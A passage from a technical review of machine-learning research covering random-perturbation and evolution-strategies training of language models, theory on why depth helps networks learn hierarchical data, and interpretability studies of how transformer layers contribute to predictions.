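For weaker models, choosing the best guesses still mattered, because many of the others were too unreliable to help the vote. Dufour and colleagues don't rule out useful structure near pretrained weights, but RandOpt's high scores are no longer good evidence for it. The density measurements are better evidence because they come from single altered copies without a vote, although some of those copies may also have improved only in formatting.

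### Why billions of dimensions are no obstacle

In a space with billions of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any useful one, so it seems strange that a few thousand guesses ever find an improvement. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, resolve this with a short calculation. Let $a$ be the gradient of the score, which points in the direction of fastest improvement. For small changes, the score rises by approximately

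$$a\cdot\epsilon=a_1\epsilon_1+a_2\epsilon_2+\dots$$

Each $\epsilon_i$ is an independent random number with standard deviation $\sigma$, so the sum has standard deviation $\sigma|a|$, where $|a|$ is the length of the gradient. The number of parameters does not appear. The best of $N$ guesses is expected to gain about

$$\sigma|a|\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

Suppose a typical guess changes a model's accuracy by 1 percentage point, so $\sigma|a|=1$. The formula then predicts that the best of 5,000 guesses will gain 4.1 points. The true figure is about 3.7, because the formula is exact only in the limit of very many guesses. Both figures are the same for a model with a thousand parameters as for one with seven billion. Doubling the predicted gain requires raising the number of guesses to the fourth power, to about 600 trillion.

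The length of the random change grows with the number of parameters $d$ and is about $\sigma\sqrt d$. With 7 billion parameters and $\sigma=0.001$, the length is 84. A step straight along the gradient would gain the same 3.7 points as the best random guess with a length of only 0.0037. The random guess moves about 23,000 times as far as necessary, almost entirely in directions irrelevant to the task. Random search can succeed only if the network has enough slack for this extra movement to do little harm.

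The calculation assumes that the extra movement does no harm. To test when this roughly holds, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko compared the effects of the changes $\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ on the smallest Qwen2.5 model. The effects were mostly opposite at $\sigma=0.0001$, but at larger values both changes tended to do damage. Gan and Isola used noise at least ten times the smaller value, which is consistent with the near-zero density they found for that model. The formula therefore explains why the number of dimensions is not an obstacle in itself, but it doesn't explain why larger models withstand larger noise. Even with the smaller noise, success depended on the task. Random search followed by a vote added about 10 points on yes-or-no reading questions but gave no useful improvement on a set of science questions.

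### How few directions training needs

If most directions are irrelevant to a task, adjusting only a few numbers should be enough to train a model. Researchers test this by freezing a model's weights, adding a mixture of $d$ fixed random changes to them, and training only the amount of each change. The smallest $d$ that works is called the intrinsic dimension. Aghajanyan and colleagues showed in 2020 that a very small $d$ is often enough to adapt a pretrained language model, as Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026) recount in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*.

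Larsen and colleagues later gave a geometric explanation for why training along $d$ random directions starts to succeed quite suddenly as $d$ grows. Suppose a model has a million weights, and the good settings are those that satisfy 500 linear equations. Training along 500 random directions gives 500 equations in 500 unknowns, which almost always have a solution, but with 499 directions they almost never do. The intrinsic dimension therefore depends on how many constraints the task imposes, and the other 999,500 dimensions are slack.

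Real losses are curved and allow some error, which makes the threshold harder to predict. Cheng and colleagues derived a formula for the threshold when the loss is bowl-shaped. It depends on whether the solution lies in a steep or a flat direction from the starting point, so two problems with the same curvatures and distance to the solution can need different numbers of random directions. Gan and Isola also cite a 2026 experiment by Morris and colleagues in which a language model learned mathematical reasoning tasks through changes to only 13 parameters.

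The useful directions can change as training proceeds. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko made small GPT-2 models forget a task by training them on another, and then briefly retrained them on both. The directions of the first ten retraining steps accounted for about 77% of the total change in the weights, while the strongest gradient directions at the start accounted for only 15%. They also looked for a small set of strong gradient directions in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but could not distinguish such a set from an artefact of having too few samples.

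### Learning from copies that are all worse

Evolution strategies use random changes more efficiently than RandOpt because they learn from bad guesses too. At each step, the method makes $N$ altered copies of a model, scores them and moves the weights by a weighted average of the changes:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{old}}+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}Z_i\,\epsilon_i.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the step size, and $Z_i$ is how many standard deviations above the average copy $i$ scored, so changes that scored below average count negatively.

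Earlier researchers used 10,000 copies or more for networks with at most a few million parameters. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) needed only 30 for models with up to 8 billion. They raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Countdown from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the best GRPO run reached 32.5%. The gap was smaller for a newer 4-billion-parameter model in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, where Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) reported 75.1% accuracy with 100 steps of evolution strategies and 74.5% with GRPO.

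Thirty randomly changed copies can be enough to train a model even if they don't happen to include any that are better than the original. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on Countdown and small Sudoku puzzles. At first, many of the copies did better than the current model. Partway through, almost none did, yet the model kept improving.

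This is possible because random changes in so many dimensions all have nearly the same length, so they do similar amounts of general damage. If three copies score 8, 10 and 12 points below the current model, the first is 2 points better than the average copy, so its change probably contains something useful. Averaging the changes then cancels much of the irrelevant movement. With the settings Dailey and colleagues used, the final update is about 1/11 as long as a single random change. In their model of the process, damage grows with the square of the length, so the update does only about 1/120 as much damage as a single random change.

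When the random changes were smaller, more of the changed copies beat the current model, but training made less progress. Tiny changes to the weights make the score vary irregularly, which hides the small differences between good and bad directions. The fraction of random changes that improve a model is therefore a poor guide to how well a search method can train it.

Even after averaging, the update moves about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in the useful one. Hoy and colleagues found that after 100 steps on Countdown, evolution strategies had moved the weights 87 times as far as GRPO. After 400 steps on four tasks, the distance had doubled, as it would in a random walk. The two methods' changes were nearly perpendicular, but accuracy did not collapse anywhere on the straight line between the two final models. This is more direct evidence of slack than RandOpt's scores,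 because the model still worked after its weights had moved a long way in mostly random directions.

The extra movement did some harm, because directions that are irrelevant to one task can matter for others. After training on the four tasks in turn, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies but rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, however, the model scored higher with evolution strategies (81.9%) than with GRPO (78.4%).

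### Training a language model from scratch without backpropagation

Evolution strategies do not need a pretrained model. Dailey and colleagues also used them to train a 60,000-parameter network, starting from random weights, on handwritten digits. Again the network improved even though almost all its randomly changed copies were worse than it was. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch without backpropagation, the usual method of calculating gradients. All its weights were 8-bit whole numbers, and its only nonlinearity came from limiting values to the 8-bit range.

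With up to 1,048,576 altered copies at each step, the model reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 8 for random guessing. A Transformer with the same number of layers and the same width, trained with backpropagation and plain SGD, reached 3.58. But the largest run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the Transformer, and the model did much worse with only two copies per step. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the two models had different designs and SGD is not the usual optimiser for Transformers.

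Sarkar and colleagues proved that, under certain smoothness conditions, evolution strategies approach ordinary gradient ascent on the score as the number of parameters grows, provided the noise shrinks fast enough. In that limit, the method estimates the gradient, but uses a lot of computation to do so. The experiment shows that a language model can learn without backpropagation, but the method still searches by improving the weights step by step, unlike guess and check.

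### What pretraining has to supply

RandOpt, which takes only one random step from its starting point, depends on pretraining. When Gan and Isola started from untrained weights, its accuracy on Countdown stayed near zero at every model size. RandOpt also did not improve a pretrained GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters. To study the cause, they trained a small network to continue curves such as straight lines, sine waves and square waves. They then made 1,000 copies of the network, each with a random change to its weights, and checked which copies best continued a particular straight line.

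Without pretraining, small random changes to the weights hardly affected the network's predictions, and none of the changed copies came close to fitting the line. After pretraining on many kinds of curve, different changes produced different plausible continuations, and some fitted the line well. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the original network was already nearly perfect, so random changes could not improve it. In this example, random changes produced useful variety only when the training data was varied. Gan and Isola leave open whether the same is true of language models.

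*On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) offers an explanation for language models. The researchers adapted 18 models to 17 tasks by adding one learned vector to the internal signals at each layer. The vector was the same for every question, so the original model still had to do all the work specific to each question. Average accuracy rose from 62.0% to 74.6%, about the same as with LoRA, a standard adaptation method that trains many more parameters. This suggests that the models already had most of the necessary abilities and only needed a small change to use them.

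On this account, a random change to the weights helps when it happens to shift the model in a suitable direction. Gröger and colleagues tested this on nine behaviours, such as answering in a particular language. They measured how far they could scale or rotate the learned vectors before losing half the improvement, and then tried 300 random changes to the weights. The random changes produced no lasting improvement in the quarter of cases with the least room for error, but they did in 17% of those with the most. The trend fits their explanation, although the search usually failed even in the most favourable cases.

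They also traced when these abilities appeared by testing versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in training. After 9 billion tokens, the added vectors raised accuracy on text classification from 57% to 86%. But on science questions and several other kinds of tasks, the adapted model did no better than always giving the most common answer until it had seen about 105 billion tokens. Earlier versions had little ability on these tasks for the vectors to bring out.

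The slack around a pretrained model is therefore partly a product of pretraining. It helps explain why post-training can be easy and why very different methods reach similar accuracy. It cannot explain how gradient descent got from random weights to weights with so many useful solutions nearby, because those solutions were not near the starting point. Extra width may have kept training from getting stuck, but that is a different kind of slack, and it does not explain why the network learned abilities that carry over to many tasks.

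## What depth lets gradient descent learn

A deep network can represent some functions with far fewer units than a shallow one. This helps training only if gradient descent can find those functions, and it can't find the ones where depth saves the most units. The tasks where depth demonstrably helps are built up in levels, and even the lowest level has some detectable effect on the labels.

### Folding a line a million times

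The standard example is a function that folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half:

$$t(x)=2\,\sigma(x)-4\,\sigma(x-\tfrac12),$$

where $\sigma$ is ReLU. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, $t(x)$ rises to 1 and falls back to 0, so its graph has two straight pieces. If a second layer applies $t$ to the output of the first, the graph goes up and down twice and has four pieces. Each further layer doubles the number, so 20 layers of two units each produce $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ pieces.

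A network with one hidden layer needs 1,048,575 units to produce the same graph, because each ReLU unit adds at most one bend. *A lattice-based approach to the expressivity of deep ReLU neural networks* (2019) gives the general rule that placing $w$ zigzags of $p$ pieces each side by side gives about $wp$ pieces, while stacking $L$ of them in successive layers gives $p^L$.

A shallow network cannot closely approximate the folded line either, unless it has very many units. In *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, Telgarsky (2016) counted the intervals on which a function stays above or below ½. If one function has a tenth as many of these intervals as another, it is on the wrong side of ½ throughout at least 40% of the other's intervals. He used this to prove that, for every whole number $k$, some ReLU network with $2k^3+8$ layers and $3k^3+12$ units cannot be approximated well by any network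 with at most $k$ layers and at most $2^k$ units. For $k=20$, the deep network has 24,012 units, and a network of 20 layers would need more than a million to approximate it well. With a single input, the deep network has only five distinct parameters, so its description is also very short.

### A target with no slope towards it

In *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) asked whether gradient descent can learn such functions. Their simplest target is the Cantor set, formed by removing the middle third of an interval, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on for $n$ rounds. Points in the remaining pieces belong to one class and points in the gaps to the other. A ReLU network with $2n+1$ layers, each 10 units wide, can separate the classes perfectly if there is a small margin between them, because its layers can fold the pieces on top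 of one another.

Suppose all the examples from the gaps come from the last round. The intervals that existed just before that round are so short that a network with random weights almost certainly has no bend inside any of them. Its output on each interval is therefore a straight line, but to fit the examples it would have to be high over the outer thirds and low over the middle third. Raising the line helps the outer thirds as much as it hurts the middle, and tilting it helps one outer third as much as it hurts the other, so the gradient is zero and training cannot start.

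According to their bound, a network of 77 layers with 10 units each has at least a 99% chance of starting with zero gradient on a Cantor set of 38 rounds, although it could represent that set perfectly. Random batches would move the weights a little, but the loss is so flat that these steps are very unlikely to lead to a useful solution.

Gradient descent learns a fractal much better when some of the training examples come from its larger gaps. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz trained networks on 50,000 points from a two-dimensional Cantor set with five levels. When they spread the examples from the gaps evenly over the levels, a sufficiently wide five-layer network made almost no errors, and deeper networks did better than shallower ones. As they moved these examples towards the finest level, accuracy dropped sharply. Other fractals gave similar results, except for one with fewer pieces, on which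 wide networks did well either way.

*The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) proved a more general version. Under certain conditions on the starting weights and the data, gradient descent on a deep network makes no noticeable progress on a target unless some three-layer network can do at least slightly better than always answering zero. The three-layer network may be far wider than anyone would train, so the theorem excludes only extreme targets, including Telgarsky's folds. A target that needs depth must have a rough shallow approximation to be learnable, but having one does not guarantee that training will get any further.

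### Easy terms that lead to hard ones

Staircase functions show how a rough approximation can help with the rest of a target. Suppose there are 50 inputs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the target is

$$y=x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3.$$

Suppose a unit computes $\sigma(w\cdot x)$, where $\sigma$ is a smooth activation. While the network's output is still small, the slope for the weight $w_i$ is proportional to the average of $y\,x_i\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)$ over all inputs. At first the weights are close to zero, so $\sigma'$ is nearly constant and the slope is roughly proportional to the average of $y\,x_i$. This average is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for the other 49 coordinates, so only $w_1$ grows.

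The growth of $w_1$ changes the slope for $w_2$. The factor $\sigma'(w_1x_1)$ now has one value when $x_1=1$ and usually another when $x_1=-1$, so it can be written as $A+Bx_1$. The slope for $w_2$ is then proportional to

$$A\times\text{average}(y\,x_2)+B\times\text{average}(y\,x_1x_2)=A\times0+B\times1=B.$$

Once $w_2$ has grown too, $\sigma'$ generally contains a multiple of $x_1x_2$, which gives $w_3$ a slope in the same way. The slopes for the other 47 inputs remain zero. If the target were only the parity $x_1x_2x_3$, training would have no such first step.

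Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz showed in 2022 that a broader version of this staircase condition is necessary and nearly sufficient for SGD to learn functions of a few inputs with two-layer networks. Learning easy terms before hard ones therefore does not require depth. To find out what extra layers add, researchers need tasks in which storing and reusing intermediate results helps.

### The random hierarchy model

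Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, designed an artificial task of this kind, called the random hierarchy model. It generates each example from its class, much as a grammar generates a sentence:

1. Choose one of $n_c$ classes.
2. Replace the class with a group of $s$ high-level symbols, chosen from $m$ equivalent groups.
3. Replace each of those symbols with a group of $s$ lower-level symbols, again chosen from $m$ equivalent groups.
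4. Continue until the rules have been applied at all $L$ levels, which gives an input of $s^L$ symbols.

The researchers choose the rules at random once and keep them fixed. No group can come from two different symbols, so every input has exactly one correct class. The network receives only the final string and the class, so it has to learn which groups are synonyms, meaning they come from the same higher-level symbol.

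With 8 classes, 8 synonyms per symbol, groups of 2 and 3 levels, each input has 8 symbols, and there are $8^8$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks need about

$$P^*\approx n_c\,m^L$$

training examples to reduce their error to a tenth of the error from guessing. In this case that is $8\times8^3=4{,}096$ examples, or one in 4,096 of all possible inputs. A fourth level would raise the number of possible inputs to about 280 trillion but the number of examples needed to only 32,768.

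The formula fitted convolutional networks with $L+1$ layers well, and fully connected networks with more than $L$ layers gave similar results. Networks with a single hidden layer needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs, which grows exponentially with input length. However, Cagnetta and colleagues measured how many examples these networks needed only for the smallest hierarchy, with two levels and groups of two.

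Depth alone was not enough. Deep networks also needed exponentially many examples when the researchers scaled them so that their internal representations hardly changed during training, even if their layers matched the levels of the task. Feature learning is therefore essential for this task, unlike in the experiments on random Boolean functions.

### How the labels reveal synonyms

A small example shows where the information about synonyms comes from. Suppose class 1 becomes AB or CA, and class 2 becomes AC or BB. At the next level, A becomes xy or zz, B becomes yx or xz, and C becomes zy or yy. The input "zyxy" therefore comes from CA and belongs to class 1. A learner that doesn't know the rules can count how often each opening pair occurs in each class.

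| Opening pair | Hidden symbol | Share of examples in class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| xy | A | 50% |
| zz | A | 50% |
| yx | B | 0% |
| xz | B | 0% |
| zy | C | 100% |
| yy | C | 100% |

Synonyms have the same share, because the class depends only on the hidden symbol. The learner can group the pairs by their shares and replace each pair with a single symbol, which halves the length of the input. It can then repeat the process until only the class remains.

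In a larger hierarchy, the differences between the shares are fainter. Within one class, the rules offer $m^L$ ways to produce the group at a given position. With $v$ symbols per level there are $mv$ possible groups, so each comes up $m^L/(mv)$ times on average. Because the rules are random, this number varies from group to group by a relative amount of about

$$\text{signal}\approx\left(\frac{m^L}{mv}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

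A training set of $P$ examples contains about $P/(n_cmv)$ examples with a particular class and a particular group at that position, so counting them gives a relative error of about

$$\text{noise}\approx\left(\frac{P}{n_cmv}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

The noise falls to the size of the signal at $P=n_cm^L$ examples, which is the number the networks needed. With three levels and 8 symbols per level, the signal is about 35%, and the noise falls to that size at 4,096 examples. With four levels, the signal is 12.5%, and the noise doesn't fall that far until 32,768 examples.

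Two experiments support this explanation. Cagnetta and colleagues replaced groups in the input with synonyms and measured how much the networks' internal signals changed. The signals became insensitive to these replacements at the training-set size where the networks began to classify new examples correctly. The second layer was insensitive to replacements at the lowest level, and later layers were also insensitive to replacements at higher levels.

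The researchers then chose rules that made every group equally common in every class, so no single part of the input carried information about the class. Deep networks with a matching structure did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. The task was just as hierarchical as before, so hierarchy alone does not make a task learnable, and the parts also have to be correlated with the class.

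This model suggests one way a network could learn skills that carry over to other tasks. Suppose a second task uses the same lower-level rules but different rules for turning classes into symbols. A network that has already learned the lower levels has only one level left to learn, for which the formula gives $8\times8=64$ examples instead of 4,096. These figures are extrapolated from the formula, not measured.

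### Fewer dimensions after each layer

The same idea applies to tasks with continuous inputs. Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, studied targets that take $d$ inputs but depend on far fewer intermediate quantities. In one example, the target forms $\sqrt d$ weighted sums of the inputs, applies a cubic polynomial to each, and combines the results into a single number $h$. The output is $\tanh(h)$.

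With 10,000 inputs, there are 100 intermediate sums. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, the number of examples needed depends on the method:

- A kernel method, which uses a fixed representation, needs $d^2$, or 100 million, examples to do better than guessing. It needs $d^3$, or a trillion, to find a cubic approximation.
- A two-layer network can find the 100 sums with $d^{1.5}$, or a million, examples. It can then fit a cubic polynomial to those sums, but the next improvement requires terms of degree six, which take $100^6$, or a trillion, examples.
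- A three-layer network also finds the sums with a million examples. Its second layer can then learn $h$ from $100^3$, again a million, and its last layer has to learn only a function of one number.

The first layer reduces the problem from 10,000 dimensions to 100, and the second reduces it to one. The two-layer network has no place to store $h$, so it has to approximate the rest of the target directly from the 100 sums.

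Dandi and colleagues proved this for three-layer networks trained one layer at a time on inputs drawn independently from a bell curve. Their procedure takes several gradient steps on the first layer, using new examples for each step and rescaling the weights to a fixed length. It then resets the second layer, takes one large, specially adjusted step on it, and fits the last layer by regression. The target must also have low-degree components that the early steps can detect, which excludes targets like parity. For deeper targets, they proved only that a network can learn the next feature if the earlier layers are already perfect.

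They also simulated ordinary training, in which all layers change together. The results were similar to those of training the layers separately, and useful features appeared in both hidden layers at around $d^{1.5}$ examples. So the reduction in dimension doesn't seem to depend on separate training, at least for this target.

### Proofs for many layers

Two proofs from 2026 cover networks with many layers. In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved that a deep convolutional network can learn the random hierarchy model with roughly $m^L$ examples, ignoring smaller factors, which matches the estimate from counting synonyms. They did not prove that shallow networks need exponentially more examples, so that claim still rests on experiments and informal arguments.

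Their procedure trains the layers in order, starting with the one closest to the input. Each layer receives only the first group of symbols at its level and learns to predict the class from it, so it learns approximately the shares in the table above, which are the same for synonyms. A fixed random transformation then turns each combination of these outputs into a nearly independent signal for the next layer. If the errors at each level are small enough, they don't build up from one layer to the next.

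The proof requires data in which synonyms are equally common, no group is too rare, and groups with different meanings have measurably different class shares. Ren and colleagues showed that random rules usually satisfy these conditions in certain ranges of sizes. The group length is also built into the network, and its layers match the levels of the task. Only one layer changes at a time, so each stage is an ordinary regression problem with no bad local minima. This makes the proof possible, but it removes the interactions between layers that make real training hard to analyse.

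*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) considers tasks with many labels per example. A photograph might have the labels "dark area", "curve", "wheel" and "car". The simplest labels must be easy to compute from the input, and each of the others must be easy to compute from simpler labels. The algorithm receives all the correct labels for every training example, but no information about which labels are simple.

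Daniely proved that SGD can learn such a hierarchy in a residual network, in which each block adds a correction to the output of the previous one. SGD trains one block at a time and changes only the weights that produce the correction, while the block's other weights keep their random starting values. The first block learns the simplest labels. Later blocks make these predictions more reliable, until the labels at the next level become easy to compute from them. To show that a block can do this, the proof uses the polynomial $1.5z-0.5z^3$, which raises a weak score of 0.5 to 0.69, then to 0.87 when applied again, and leaves a perfect score of 1 unchanged.

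Earlier proofs covered only functions that a fairly shallow circuit could compute. Daniely's result extends to extremely deep circuits, because the output of any circuit of moderate size can be one of the labels if its intermediate results are labels too. Some of these functions, such as cryptographic codes, could be practically impossible to learn from the final label alone. The result is compatible with the limit Malach and colleagues found for single targets, since the easy labels give training a way to start.

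Much of the success therefore comes from the supervision. Daniely suggests that people provide this supervision unintentionally, because the internet contains huge numbers of labels and explanations, from simple to complex. Language models could then learn difficult concepts because their training data also contain easier ones. This is a plausible account of how general abilities might arise, but the theorem doesn't establish it. Training examples usually come with one label rather than a complete list of labels, and Daniely notes that nobody has proved that gradient-based training of networks succeeds in that case.

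### When later layers correct earlier ones

In practice, engineers train all the layers of a network together. Daniely expects this to work better than training them separately, because a later layer can start using a feature as soon as that feature is good enough. Joint training also lets later layers improve earlier ones, which Allen-Zhu and Li called backward feature correction in 2023.

Suppose the target is $y=x+0.1x^3$, where $x$ comes from a standard normal distribution. The first layer computes $z=wx$, and the second adds $cz^3$. The correct values are $w=1$ and $c=0.1$. If the first layer trains alone, it settles at $w=1.3$, because a steeper line captures part of the cubic term. The mean squared error is then 0.06. If we freeze $w$ there and train only $c$, the error falls to 0.036 and stays there. If we train both, the second layer learns the cubic term, so the steeper line no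 longer reduces the error. The weight $w$ then returns to 1, and the error falls to zero.

Ren and colleagues explain that their proof works because the random hierarchy model avoids this problem. The model gives each layer a clean signal, so a layer that trains alone doesn't absorb errors that later layers would have to correct. Allen-Zhu and Li studied a different family of targets, made of nested quadratic functions, for which training one layer at a time can fail. Their proof needed a highly specialised algorithm, so it doesn't describe ordinary training either. The layer-by-layer proofs may therefore understate what joint training can learn, but no general theorem shows by how much.

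### How hierarchical natural data are

The targets in all these studies were designed to be hierarchical, so the results explain the success of deep learning only if natural data have a similar structure. The random hierarchy model is much more regular than language. Every group has the same length, all synonyms are equally common, and no group has two meanings. In English, phrases vary in length, some words are far more common than others, and "bank" can refer to a business or the side of a river. Cagnetta and colleagues mention errors in the rules and unequal frequencies as possible extensions of the model.

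An indirect argument for hierarchy is that other common explanations of why data are easy to learn from do not require depth. Kernel methods can take advantage of data that vary in only a few ways, or of answers that rarely change when the input changes slightly, without learning any features. If the answer depends on only a few combinations of the inputs, a network with one hidden layer can discover them. The random hierarchy model need not have any of these properties, and deep networks can still learn it from relatively few examples. This shows that a hierarchy can be enough to give deep networks an advantage, but not that it is the source of their advantage on photographs or text.

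Cagnetta and colleagues also applied their formula to CIFAR-10. With 10 classes, 3 levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms per symbol, it gives an estimate of roughly 1,000 to 30,000 training examples, which is comparable to the number modern image networks need. However, nobody has measured the number of levels or synonyms in these photographs, so the researchers chose plausible values. One more level would multiply the estimate by 5 to 15.

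Daniely argues that the existence of human teachers is evidence of a hierarchy, because people can often name the parts that lead them to a conclusion, such as the wheels and windows of a car. He proves that, in a simplified model of a brain, enough random hints of this kind turn even a very complex function into a learnable hierarchy. But he assumes that the brain computes in levels and that the hints sample every level, so the proof cannot show that real labels sample every level. He proposes testing whether a hierarchy emerges from real data when enough labels are available. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest checking language models for insensitivity to synonyms, to test whether the mechanism they found also operates on natural text.

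## How trained language models use their layers

In theory, deep networks can learn hierarchical tasks level by level, but language models may not process text this way. Their architecture would allow them either to build complex concepts out of simpler ones in successive layers or to use most of their layers to make small corrections to the same prediction.

### The residual stream

A transformer represents each token as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Every layer calculates a change to this vector and adds it. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, describe layer $l$ as

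$$h_{l+1}=h_l+a_l+m_l.$$

Here $h_l$ is the vector that enters the layer. Attention adds $a_l$, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network that processes each token separately adds $m_l$. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into a probability for every possible next token.

With two layers, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and a starting vector $x$, the final sum is

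$$x+f_1(x)+f_2\big(x+f_1(x)\big).$$

The second layer can use whatever the first has added. If the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the first layer could add "Texas" and the second could use that to find "Austin", which would be composition. But the second layer might contribute nearly the same thing even if the first had added nothing. The layers would then be making separate contributions to the answer and could work in parallel. Researchers can tell these cases apart by leaving out the first layer and checking whether the second layer's contribution changes.

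### Leaving out one layer at a time

Csordás and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model, on ten school word problems. They ran each problem with and without one of the layers and compared the later layers' contributions in the two runs. For example, if a contribution changes from (3, 4), which has a length of 5, to (3, 1), the difference has a length of 3 and the relative change is 3/5, or 0.6. They recorded the largest change over all tokens and problems, because some layers might matter only occasionally.

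Layers in the first half of the model strongly affected later ones. Layers in the second half had little effect on each other, although leaving them out changed the final prediction about as much as leaving out first-half layers. The researchers also left out layers for the earlier tokens only and measured the effect on later tokens. Leaving out second-half layers this way made almost no difference, except for a few layers at the very top. They concluded that the first half gathers and combines information, while the second half mostly adjusts the probabilities for the next token.

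If the model solved harder problems by composing more steps, it should rely more on later layers for those problems. To test this, Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score, which is the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect $e_l$ on later tokens:

$$d=\frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}.$$

Three layers with effects of 6, 3 and 1 give a score of 1.5, while effects of 1, 3 and 6 give 2.5. The score did not rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems or with the number of facts the model had to chain together to answer a question. With only 20 examples at each level, the test could have missed a small increase.

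In another test, Csordás and colleagues compared two Qwen2.5 models, one with 28 layers and one with 48. They trained linear maps to predict the vectors inside the deeper model from those inside the shallower one. If the deeper model used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, some of those layers should have had no good match. Instead, each layer matched best with the shallower model's layer at the same relative depth. The deeper model seems to spread similar work over more layers.

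Training may be the reason, because small models trained from scratch on mathematics did use more layers for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger when training scored only the answers and not the questions, whose wording is hard to predict. It was also stronger in a design that reuses the same layers. Fine-tuning a Llama model mostly failed to produce the same pattern, so the way a model learns to use its layers in pretraining may be hard to change later.

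### Does effective depth grow with difficulty?

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended these tests to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. By effective depth, they mean the point where a model stops combining information and starts refining its prediction. They located this point in three ways:

- The first measure compares the direction of each layer's contribution with that of the residual stream. Effective depth is where the layers switch from mostly cancelling what is already there to mostly strengthening it.
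- The second uses the logit lens, a technique that converts the vector at an intermediate layer into a prediction as if it were the final one. Effective depth is where the difference between this prediction and the final one falls below half its maximum.
- The third also uses the logit lens. Effective depth is where the five most likely tokens first overlap with the final five by more than 30%.

The table shows effective depth as a share of all 64 layers for the largest model and for a version trained to write long chains of reasoning.

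| Measure | Model | Choosing a sentence ending | School mathematics | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Ordinary | 69% | 73% | 73% |
| Direction | Reasoning | 67% | 67% | 73% |
| Difference from final prediction | Ordinary | 95% | 91% | 94% |
| Difference from final prediction | Reasoning | 92% | 88% | 91% |
| Overlap of top five | Ordinary | 97% | 94% | 95% |
| Overlap of top five | Reasoning | 97% | 92% | 92% |

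Neither harder tasks nor reasoning training consistently increased effective depth. Hu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models do better because they work through longer texts, not because they compute more deeply for each token. Model size also made little difference to the ratio. On school mathematics, the direction measure gave 75% for the 1.5-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model and 73% for the 32-billion-parameter one.

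The measures are too rough to rule out a modest effect. For the same model and task, the measures give effective depths from 73% to 94%. For the smallest reasoning model, the second measure gave 75% on sentence endings, 7% on school mathematics and 89% on competition mathematics. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

A more controlled experiment, in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), did find some adaptation. It used short family stories. In a two-step story, Michael has a son called John and John has a sister called Elizabeth, so the model should complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". The stories had up to ten steps. Every answer was a single token, so the model had to work out the relationship before writing anything, and the researchers did not have to average over a long answer full of easy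 words.

In several of the larger models, the right answer emerged a few layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Smaller models showed little difference. Curth and colleagues also swapped individual words' vectors between two versions of a story to trace where information moved from one word to another. Models generally used more layers to move information between words when the chain of relations was longer.

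The effect became clearer after fine-tuning on the stories. When all the weights could change, answers to longer stories emerged later in the network. But these models did worse on stories of 11 to 15 steps, which were longer than any in training. Models with only their attention weights fine-tuned still solved them. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully trained models had no layers left for extra steps. So training can make a model use its depth more adaptively without necessarily helping it generalise.

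### Early guesses and later corrections

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) followed predictions through the layers of four models, using a version of the logit lens with a learned correction for each layer. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens, such as "the" or a comma, more than 75% of the time, but only about a third of the final predictions were among those ten. By the last layer, the model had replaced about 80% of these early predictions. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". With little context, the best guess is a common word, and later layers replace it with one that fits.

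Words like "the" first became the top prediction around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. When the answer to a factual question had three tokens, the first emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Later tokens are easier to predict once the earlier ones are known, as with "City" after "New York".

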